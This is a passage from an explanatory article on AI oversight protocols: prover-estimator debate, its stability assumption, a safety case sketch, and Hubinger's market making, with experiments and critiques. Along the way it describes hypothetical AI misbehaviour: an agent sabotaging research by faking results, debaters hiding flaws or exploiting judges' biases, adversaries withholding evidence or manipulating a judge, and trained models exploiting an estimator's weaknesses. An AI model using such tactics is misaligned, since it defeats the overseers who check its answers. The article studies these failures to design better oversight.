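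However, nobody can carry out this procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists, and training still has to find one. The computing power the proof allows Bob also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 10¹⁸ for 20, so each claim must have only a few subclaims.

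Bob also needs access to the same knowledge as Alice. In an online discussion, Irving said that the guarantee would fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model that could hide flaws from him. The theory assumes that Alice's strategy is fixed before Bob chooses his. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her.

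### The stability assumption

The assumption concerns how Alice's subclaims support her claim, and says nothing about how often a judge changes sides. Let z be the list of correct answers to the q subclaims, and let M(z) be the answer they imply for the claim above them. Now replace z with a random list z′ in which each answer, considered by itself, has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable at this point if

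P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε

for every ε above 0 and every way of choosing z′ that respects the limit on individual errors. This must hold at every claim the debate could reach under Alice's way of splitting the question.

The errors may be correlated, so the assumption is stricter than it appears. Suppose there are 20 subclaims, each wrong with probability 0.05. The table shows how often the overall answer is right if the errors are independent and in the worst case.

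| How the 20 answers combine | Right if errors are independent | Right in the worst case | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of true subclaims odd?) | 56% | 0% | 20 |
| All must be true, and all are | 36% | 0% | 20 |
| More than half must be true, and 15 are | 99.95% | 85% | 3 |

With independent errors, the parity answer is little better than a coin toss, because any odd number of mistakes reverses it. In the worst case, exactly one of the 20 subclaims is wrong every time, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one. The parity is then always wrong, even though each subclaim is wrong only 5% of the time. A proof with 20 essential steps is just as fragile. The majority answer is much safer, because overturning it takes errors in at least five of the 15 true subclaims.

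Any argument with q subclaims is stable with ρ = q, because the chance that at least one answer is wrong can't exceed q × ε. Assuming stability is useful only when ρ is much smaller than q. With 20 subclaims per claim and three rounds, an honest opponent who challenges subclaims at random might need about 20³ = 8,000 debates to find a single hidden flaw. If ρ is 3, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' result suggests that a useful training signal would appear after on the order of 3³ = 27 debates. For parity, ρ is also 20, so the method doesn't reduce the number of debates needed.

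In the version Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published, the assumption limited errors in conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. This led to a mistake in the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the paper found the mistake and corrected it by limiting the error in each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### Which real questions have stable arguments

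Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the assumption to hold where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and law. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. The bus survey also does well by this measure. With 6,000 residents saying yes and 4,000 saying no, a sixth of the yes replies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 6. Yet two debaters reading out those replies in turn could reverse the judge's verdict thousands of times.

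Mathematics is the obvious difficulty, because one wrong step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims by computer in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, and keeping prover-estimator debate for less exact subclaims. But many practical questions involve both kinds. A bridge design, for example, may depend on hundreds of rough measurements and on one formula that has to be right.

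A question can also have both stable and unstable arguments. Alice needs only one stable one, and training should encourage her to find it. On the minimum wage, for instance, she could compare separate studies instead of giving a 20-step explanation. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary of the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) report proving that, under the original definition, enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible. They also point out that a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent, since ten studies that share a faulty dataset are closer to one study than to ten.

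Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. For her, the difficulty had always been telling long, fragile honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. A protocol that rejects both prevents the dishonest debater from winning but also loses the honest arguments, and she did not think it solved her original examples. She also objected that the assumption, as originally defined, excluded any argument in which errors can build up. The new definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ at each level, but a long proof still needs a large ρ.

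Irving agreed with Barnes that the result left open how often obfuscated arguments occur in practice. He said that he and his colleagues hoped to run more experiments with people and build datasets that test for such arguments. Barnes saw some hope that stable arguments are more common than her experiments suggested. Her debaters might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence.

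Another reader asked what would happen if judges had a systematic bias, such as finding cheerful claims more probable than gloomy ones. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to exploit the bias. If Bob gave accurate probabilities, the judge would disagree with him, and if he copied the judge's bias, his estimates might contradict each other. Irving agreed that this was a serious problem the protocol did not solve.

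### What a developer would have to show

The UK AI Security Institute's safety case sketch, published in May 2025, places the protocol within a larger argument. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research, inside a data centre with no outside connection. The company has to show that the agent won't sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. It must defend four claims:

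1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. At any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. This share stays small while the agent is in use, because the company continues to train it through debate.
4. The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with that many mistakes.

The stability assumption belongs to the second claim. Real training would only approximate the exhaustive search through arguments that debate is meant to replace, so a developer must show that slightly different inputs would still lead to true answers. Buhl and colleagues did not know what evidence could show this and left that part of their diagram blank. They wrote the sketch before the error in the theorem became known, so a developer would now also need to use the corrected definition.

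In the sketch, the protocol is expected to return no answer if an argument is unstable. When Alice has a stable argument, the estimator doesn't gain from the protocol returning no answer, unlike a debater who falsely claims that a question is undecidable. The system remains safe but useless on unstable questions, so its value depends on how many of a company's research questions have stable arguments.

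Buhl and colleagues also point out that prover-estimator debate does not catch a debater who defines a word differently in different subclaims. The judge sees only the final claim, so the iceberg trick could succeed again. Cross-examination would catch it but does not address obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues hope that later protocols will combine the two methods, and they conclude that current techniques are not enough for a strong safety case.

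### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long stories. Both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. Larger language models judged each final claim several times and took a majority vote. Guan and Hou updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth batch, following the advice to let Bob adapt to Alice.

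Guan and Hou report that the method consistently failed to produce truthful or robust reasoning. The models either learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or adopted strategies that conveyed no useful information. Guan and Hou conclude that an equilibrium can reward honesty and still be unreachable by ordinary training methods, a possibility the proof leaves open.

Their experiment is weak evidence against the protocol, though. The protocol requires the estimator's reward to be the negative of the prover's, but they trained the estimator to match the judge's labels for the subclaims, which would not be possible on questions where nobody can provide reliable labels. The guarantee for honest provers also assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, which is a lot to expect from such a small model. In tests before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to give a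 valid probability. Guan and Hou argue that the failure was not just a matter of scale, but testing this would take a similar experiment with much stronger models and the protocol's own rewards.

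## Training a model to predict the judge's final view

Five years before prover-estimator debate, Evan Hubinger proposed a similar pairing of an estimator and a challenger in *AI safety via market making* (2020). The estimator is trained to predict the opinion the judge will settle on after hearing all the arguments, whereas the designers of an ordinary debate hope the judge's opinion will settle along the way.

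### How the procedure works

The procedure involves a predictor, an adversary and a human judge. For a yes-or-no question, it runs as follows:

1. The predictor reads the question and predicts the probability of "yes" that the judge will give at the end.
2. The adversary writes a statement to move this prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the new statement and predicts again. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop changing or the process reaches a limit.
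4. The judge reads all the statements and gives a final probability, p*.

If pₜ is the prediction after t statements, the predictor's penalty for it is

−p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ),

which is smallest when pₜ equals p*. The adversary's reward for its next statement is |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, the distance the prediction moves. After training, the developer discards the adversary and puts questions directly to the predictor.

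In Dana's case, suppose the adversary makes the same four statements as Alice and Bob and then mentions the tram, which leaves the judge at 0.9 for the train. An untrained predictor might just give the judge's view at that moment.

| Latest statement | Untrained prediction | Adversary's reward | Predictor's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | – | 0.99 |
| The drive takes 70 minutes and the train 40 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
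| There is engineering work on the line | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| The work starts at ten in the evening | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| The station is a 25-minute walk away | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| A tram stops outside Dana's door | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The predictor would do best to answer 0.9 from the start. Its penalty would then be 0.33 every time, the lowest possible when the judge ends at 0.9, and the adversary would earn nothing. But the predictor would have to know about the tram, or work out that there might be one, before anyone mentions it.

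### A prediction that no statement can upset

The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade tickets that pay $1 if some event happens. Suppose a ticket costs $0.40 and a trader can do something that raises the chance of the event to 0.8. A trader who buys first and then acts doubles their money on average. If the price stays at $0.40 while such traders are looking for opportunities, they probably can't do anything that would change the chance much.

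In Hubinger's version, the event is the judge's final answer and the traders' actions are arguments. A stable price then estimates what the judge would believe after hearing every argument, including those that nobody has made. He calls this a sort of reflective equilibrium, a philosophers' term for beliefs that survive further reflection. The intended end point is a prediction p̂ such that, for every statement x the adversary could add,

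prediction after x ≈ p̂.

This condition covers only one further statement at a time, so it is weaker than settling. For example, with four switches and an even prior, revealing a single switch doesn't change the stairwell judge's view at first, so the process can stop at 0.5 even though four statements would have settled the question.

In another respect, the end point is more demanding than debate, because the adversary can argue for any answer, while a debate tests an answer against only one opponent's answer. For open questions, the predictor assigns a probability to every text the judge might write as a final answer, and the adversary gets more reward the further it shifts that whole distribution. Hubinger therefore expects the result to be closer to the judge's considered view than the outcome of a two-sided debate.

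### One judge who settles and one who doesn't

Suppose the judge adds up independent pieces of evidence, with total strengths of 3.75 for answer A and 4.2 for answer B, and one statement can hold all the evidence for one side. With an untrained predictor, the adversary first presents everything for B, because that moves the prediction furthest, from 0.5 to 0.015. It then presents everything for A, which brings the prediction to 0.39. No evidence remains, and the judge would have ended at 0.39 in either order. After enough training on such questions, the predictor can give 0.39 immediately.

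Suppose the judge's credence moves to 0.1 or 0.9, depending on which side the last statement it read supports. The adversary waits for the prediction, then shows the judge a statement that moves its credence away from the predicted value.

| Final prediction | Penalty if the judge ends at 0.9 | Penalty if the judge ends at 0.1 | Most the adversary can earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 2.08 | 0.8 |
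| 0.7 | 0.44 | 1.12 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.4 |

Predictions below 0.5 do equally badly in the other direction, so the safest prediction is 0.5. As long as more statements are to come, the best prediction stays at 0.5 after each one, because the next statement will override it. The predictions have converged, but the judge would still change sides after every statement that argued against the previous one.

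The 0.5 describes the judge rather than the truth, which may be clear to a better judge. It works like a declaration of no verdict, except that a user can't tell whether the judge keeps switching sides or has heard everything and settled on 50%. The version for open questions could distinguish these cases if the judge wrote a probability as the final answer. The predictor would then split its weight equally between "0.1" and "0.9" for the unstable judge, and put all of it on "0.5" for the settled one.

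An unstable judge can also lead to a prediction that favors one side. If the judge ends at 0.2 or 0.9 depending on the last statement, the safest prediction is 0.55. A user would read this as a weak "yes", but it reflects only that the judge is a little easier to push toward "yes".

### An adversary that holds something back

Hubinger's scheme resembles Katja Grace's older idea, in "How to buy a truth from a liar", of paying an untrustworthy expert whenever the expert's information changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano eventually rejected that idea because the expert could earn more by giving the information in tiny pieces. In Dana's case, the adversary got a reward of 2.65 by alternating between facts for and against the train. If it had put all five facts in one statement, the prediction would have gone straight from 0.35 to 0.9, and the adversary's reward would have been only 0.55.

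The proposal therefore needs a myopic adversary, one that maximises the reward for its next statement and ignores later ones. Such an adversary should put everything that pushes in its chosen direction into a single statement. Hubinger considers the need for myopia an advantage because he thinks violations would be easier to detect. Debaters have to plan several statements ahead, so a developer who wants to rule out planning beyond the debate has to find out how far their plans extend. With a myopic adversary, any planning ahead is a warning sign. He suggests that the judge, with help from the predictor, should estimate how likely each model is to be planning ahead, and that training should penalise the model accordingly.

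In the online discussion of the post, one reader doubted that training would reach the intended end point even so. Suppose the question is how many of 1,000 tossed coins came up heads, and the judge can read only ten statements, each revealing one coin. The judge counts every unseen coin as half a head, so each statement moves the estimate by half a head. If the adversary picks coins at random, the predictor can't foresee which way the estimate will move, and the adversary earns about 0.5 per statement for as long as the process lasts.

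If there were few enough coins for the judge to see them all, the predictor could give the true number immediately, and the adversary would earn nothing. The reader argued that the adversary would do better to reveal a coin on some turns and say nothing on others, which would keep the predictor uncertain.

Hubinger replied that this adversary isn't myopic in his sense. It gains only because its habit of staying silent influenced what the predictor learned earlier, whereas a myopic adversary treats the predictor as fixed. The reader answered that ordinary training would still reward the habit. Hubinger thought some common training methods would at least not push the adversary away from myopia, but he agreed that guaranteeing myopia would take an additional constraint, and that nobody knew whether his proposed checks would work.

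His reply is a good answer to an adversary that sacrifices reward now to earn more later, but in some cases the adversary earns an immediate reward by withholding information. Suppose the judge will read one statement and starts at 0.5, and a certain document would raise its credence to 1. If the predictor answers 1, the adversary can withhold the document, leaving the judge at 0.5 and earning a reward of 0.5. If the predictor answers 0.5, the adversary earns the same reward by producing the document. In the only equilibrium, the adversary produces the document half the time and the predictor answers 0.75, even though the judge's final credence is always either 0.5 or 1.

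Continuing until the predictions stop changing doesn't obviously help. If the predictor predicts that the document will come out later, it will keep outputting 1, and the process will stop before the judge has seen the document. The right prediction depends on the adversary making its arguments, but the adversary has no reason to make them once the predictor is right. The same reader had worried more generally that there might be no stable end point, or that the only one might be one where the answer is right only some of the time.

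### How much a judge can read

The discussion also compared the two methods on questions too large for the judge. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers, and the judge can check only one sum of two numbers at a time. In a debate that narrows the dispute, ten challenges are enough, because the opponent can attack any false subtotal. In market making, nobody defends the subtotals, so the judge has no reason to trust them and would need about a thousand statements to reach the total.

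The reader who made this comparison matched debate to the complexity class PSPACE, because one path through a debate can stand for a whole tree of arguments. They matched market making to NP, because its judge has to reach the right conclusion from the statements alone. NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof short enough for the judge to check.

Hubinger's answer was to let the adversary quote the predictor. Suppose the judge listens to only two kinds of argument. One says that the sum of a single number is that number. The other quotes the predictor's most likely sums for the two halves of a list and adds them. If the predictor is wrong about a single number, the adversary can gain by pointing it out, so in the long run the predictor gets these right. It then has to get pairs right, because the adversary could quote its correct answers for the two numbers and add them,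 and so on up to lists of 1,024 numbers. A fully trained predictor would give the right total without any statements. Hubinger argued that this extends the method to R, the class of all problems that a computer program can decide.

The argument assumes that the predictor is already right about everything smaller. Early in training it won't be, and the judge will reward conclusions that rest on the predictor's mistakes. Another reader pointed out that small errors also add up. If each addition is right 99.9% of the time, a total that depends on 1,023 of them has only a 36% chance of containing no mistake.

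Quoting the predictor also makes circular arguments possible. The adversary could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing a prediction that the judge will accept 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that by citing a prediction that the judge will accept 8 − 5 = 2. The judge would catch this with small numbers, but with long equations the judge might be able to check only the rearrangement, not the arithmetic. The predictions could then be stable but wrong, since each supports the other.

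Hubinger thought a judge could in theory insist that every claim rest on simpler ones. The critic accepted this for arithmetic but doubted that judges could do it in practice, because most questions, such as whether a minimum wage reduces employment, have no obvious simpler versions. The critic also conceded that a true answer might have so many arguments leading to it that one of them would usually break the circle. Both wanted to see experiments. A debate offers somewhat better protection, because the judge sees the whole path and the opponent can point out any circle short enough to fit in the transcript.

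### Errors that outlast every reply

Once the predictor is right, any argument that changes its prediction makes it less accurate. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) notes that market making, like debate, sometimes rewards misleading arguments for this kind of reason. Suppose 100 numbers add up to about 1,000. The adversary might pick two of the largest, 20 and 30, claim to have picked them at random, and conclude that the total is about 2,500.

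Hubinger argues that lies stop being rewarded if a later statement can expose them. He proposes letting each new version of the adversary cross-examine a copy of the version that wrote the previous statement. If a lie moves the prediction from 0.4 to 0.8, exposing it moves the prediction back and earns the adversary a reward of 0.4. Over time the predictor learns that such lies never affect the judge's final view and stops changing its prediction in response to them.

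This works only if the judge finds the argument exposing a lie more convincing than the lie. Hubinger conceded that some incorrect arguments might remain more persuasive than any correct one even after the judge had heard every possible counterargument. He thought, though not strongly, that market making probably handled this problem better than debate because it isn't limited to two sides. Where market making doesn't handle it, more training makes things worse, because the model gets better at predicting a mistaken view that the judge will never give up.

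Another commenter described an extreme case in which the first statement manipulates the judge into giving an extreme answer and refusing to read further. Every later prediction would then be identical and would match the judge's view exactly, so the process would meet its stopping condition. The commenter added that debate has the same weakness.

Some questions would also take longer to settle than any in the training set. One participant imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, which people still argue about more than three centuries later. If training always stops after a fixed number of statements, the predictor may learn to predict the judge's view at that point, which on such a question could depend mostly on the judge's background and temperament. Training only on questions that converge avoids this problem during training, but it is unclear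 what the predictor will do with harder questions. Hubinger said he couldn't really answer this. He presented market making as a good target for training and did not claim to know how to make a model pursue it.

### Tests with language models

The proposal attracted little follow-up work. In 2025, the Alignment Forum's *Market making (AI safety technique)* page listed three posts, including Hubinger's own. Holmes (2024) showed in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* that openly available language models could play the two roles. His notebook omitted the training steps, and he did not evaluate whether the method works.

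Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) ran the first substantial test in *From Competition to Coordination*, using 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families on questions about facts, common sense and everyday ethics. One copy of a model acted as market maker and gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy, the trader, was told to write a one-sentence argument that would move that probability as far as possible, without making anything up. The market maker then judged again, and the process repeated until it had given ten judgments or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

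They compared each model's final judgment with its first. The figures are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model family | TruthfulQA (facts) | Scruples (dilemmas) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS (common sense) | ETHICS (justice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Qwen | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.1 | +10.0 |
| Llama | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

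Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in 22. The changes ranged from a gain of 20.1 points, for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the justice questions, to a loss of 3.5 points. Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most because they can follow the arguments but are still unsure enough to change their answers. The Qwen results roughly fit this explanation, but in the GPT family the smallest model gained most on every question set, and the largest Llama model had its family's biggest gain, 17 points on TruthfulQA.

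They also state that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but they don't break this figure down by model or question set, and they mention that debate produced larger relative gains in some configurations. This is too little evidence to show which method is better.

More importantly for whether the judge's view settles, they don't report how often the probabilities converged or how many runs reached the limit of ten judgments. Their stopping condition is also loose. Probabilities of 0.41, 0.59 and 0.41 meet it, although the verdict has flipped twice. So do 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which might be the start of a steady climb. A run can stop after as few as two arguments from the trader.

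The experiment also differs from the 2020 proposal in two more important ways. It has no separate judge, so the market maker gives its own current opinion, as the untrained predictor did in Dana's case, rather than predicting anyone's final view. Gho and colleagues also didn't train either copy, so neither could learn to anticipate arguments or exploit the other's habits. The experiment therefore couldn't have produced the end point that Hubinger hoped training would reach or the withholding that his critic feared.

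The experiment is closer to a test of a judge under repeated challenge, and the challenges could be poor ones. In the published sample prompt, the market maker assigns a probability of 0.0 to the claim that cleaning dishes with dishwashing liquid is morally wrong. The trader can only move that probability upwards, so it must either argue that washing the dishes is immoral or leave the probability unchanged. Accuracy usually rose under such instructions, which is mildly encouraging. But the comparison lacks a version in which the market maker revises its prediction without hearing from the trader, so the arguments may account for little of the gain.

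*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a further reason to suspect this. The paper cites market making but tests only debate and one-sided advice, on programming and visual logic puzzles. A critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. A trader that is a copy of the market maker has no such advantage. In the experiments, a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

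No later study appears to have repeated the market-making experiment or trained a predictor and an adversary together as Hubinger proposed. The coin example would be an easy place to start, since his critic suggested simulating it in a few lines of code. Because the right answer is known, the simulation would show whether the predictor learns to report it or the adversary learns to keep some of the coins hidden.
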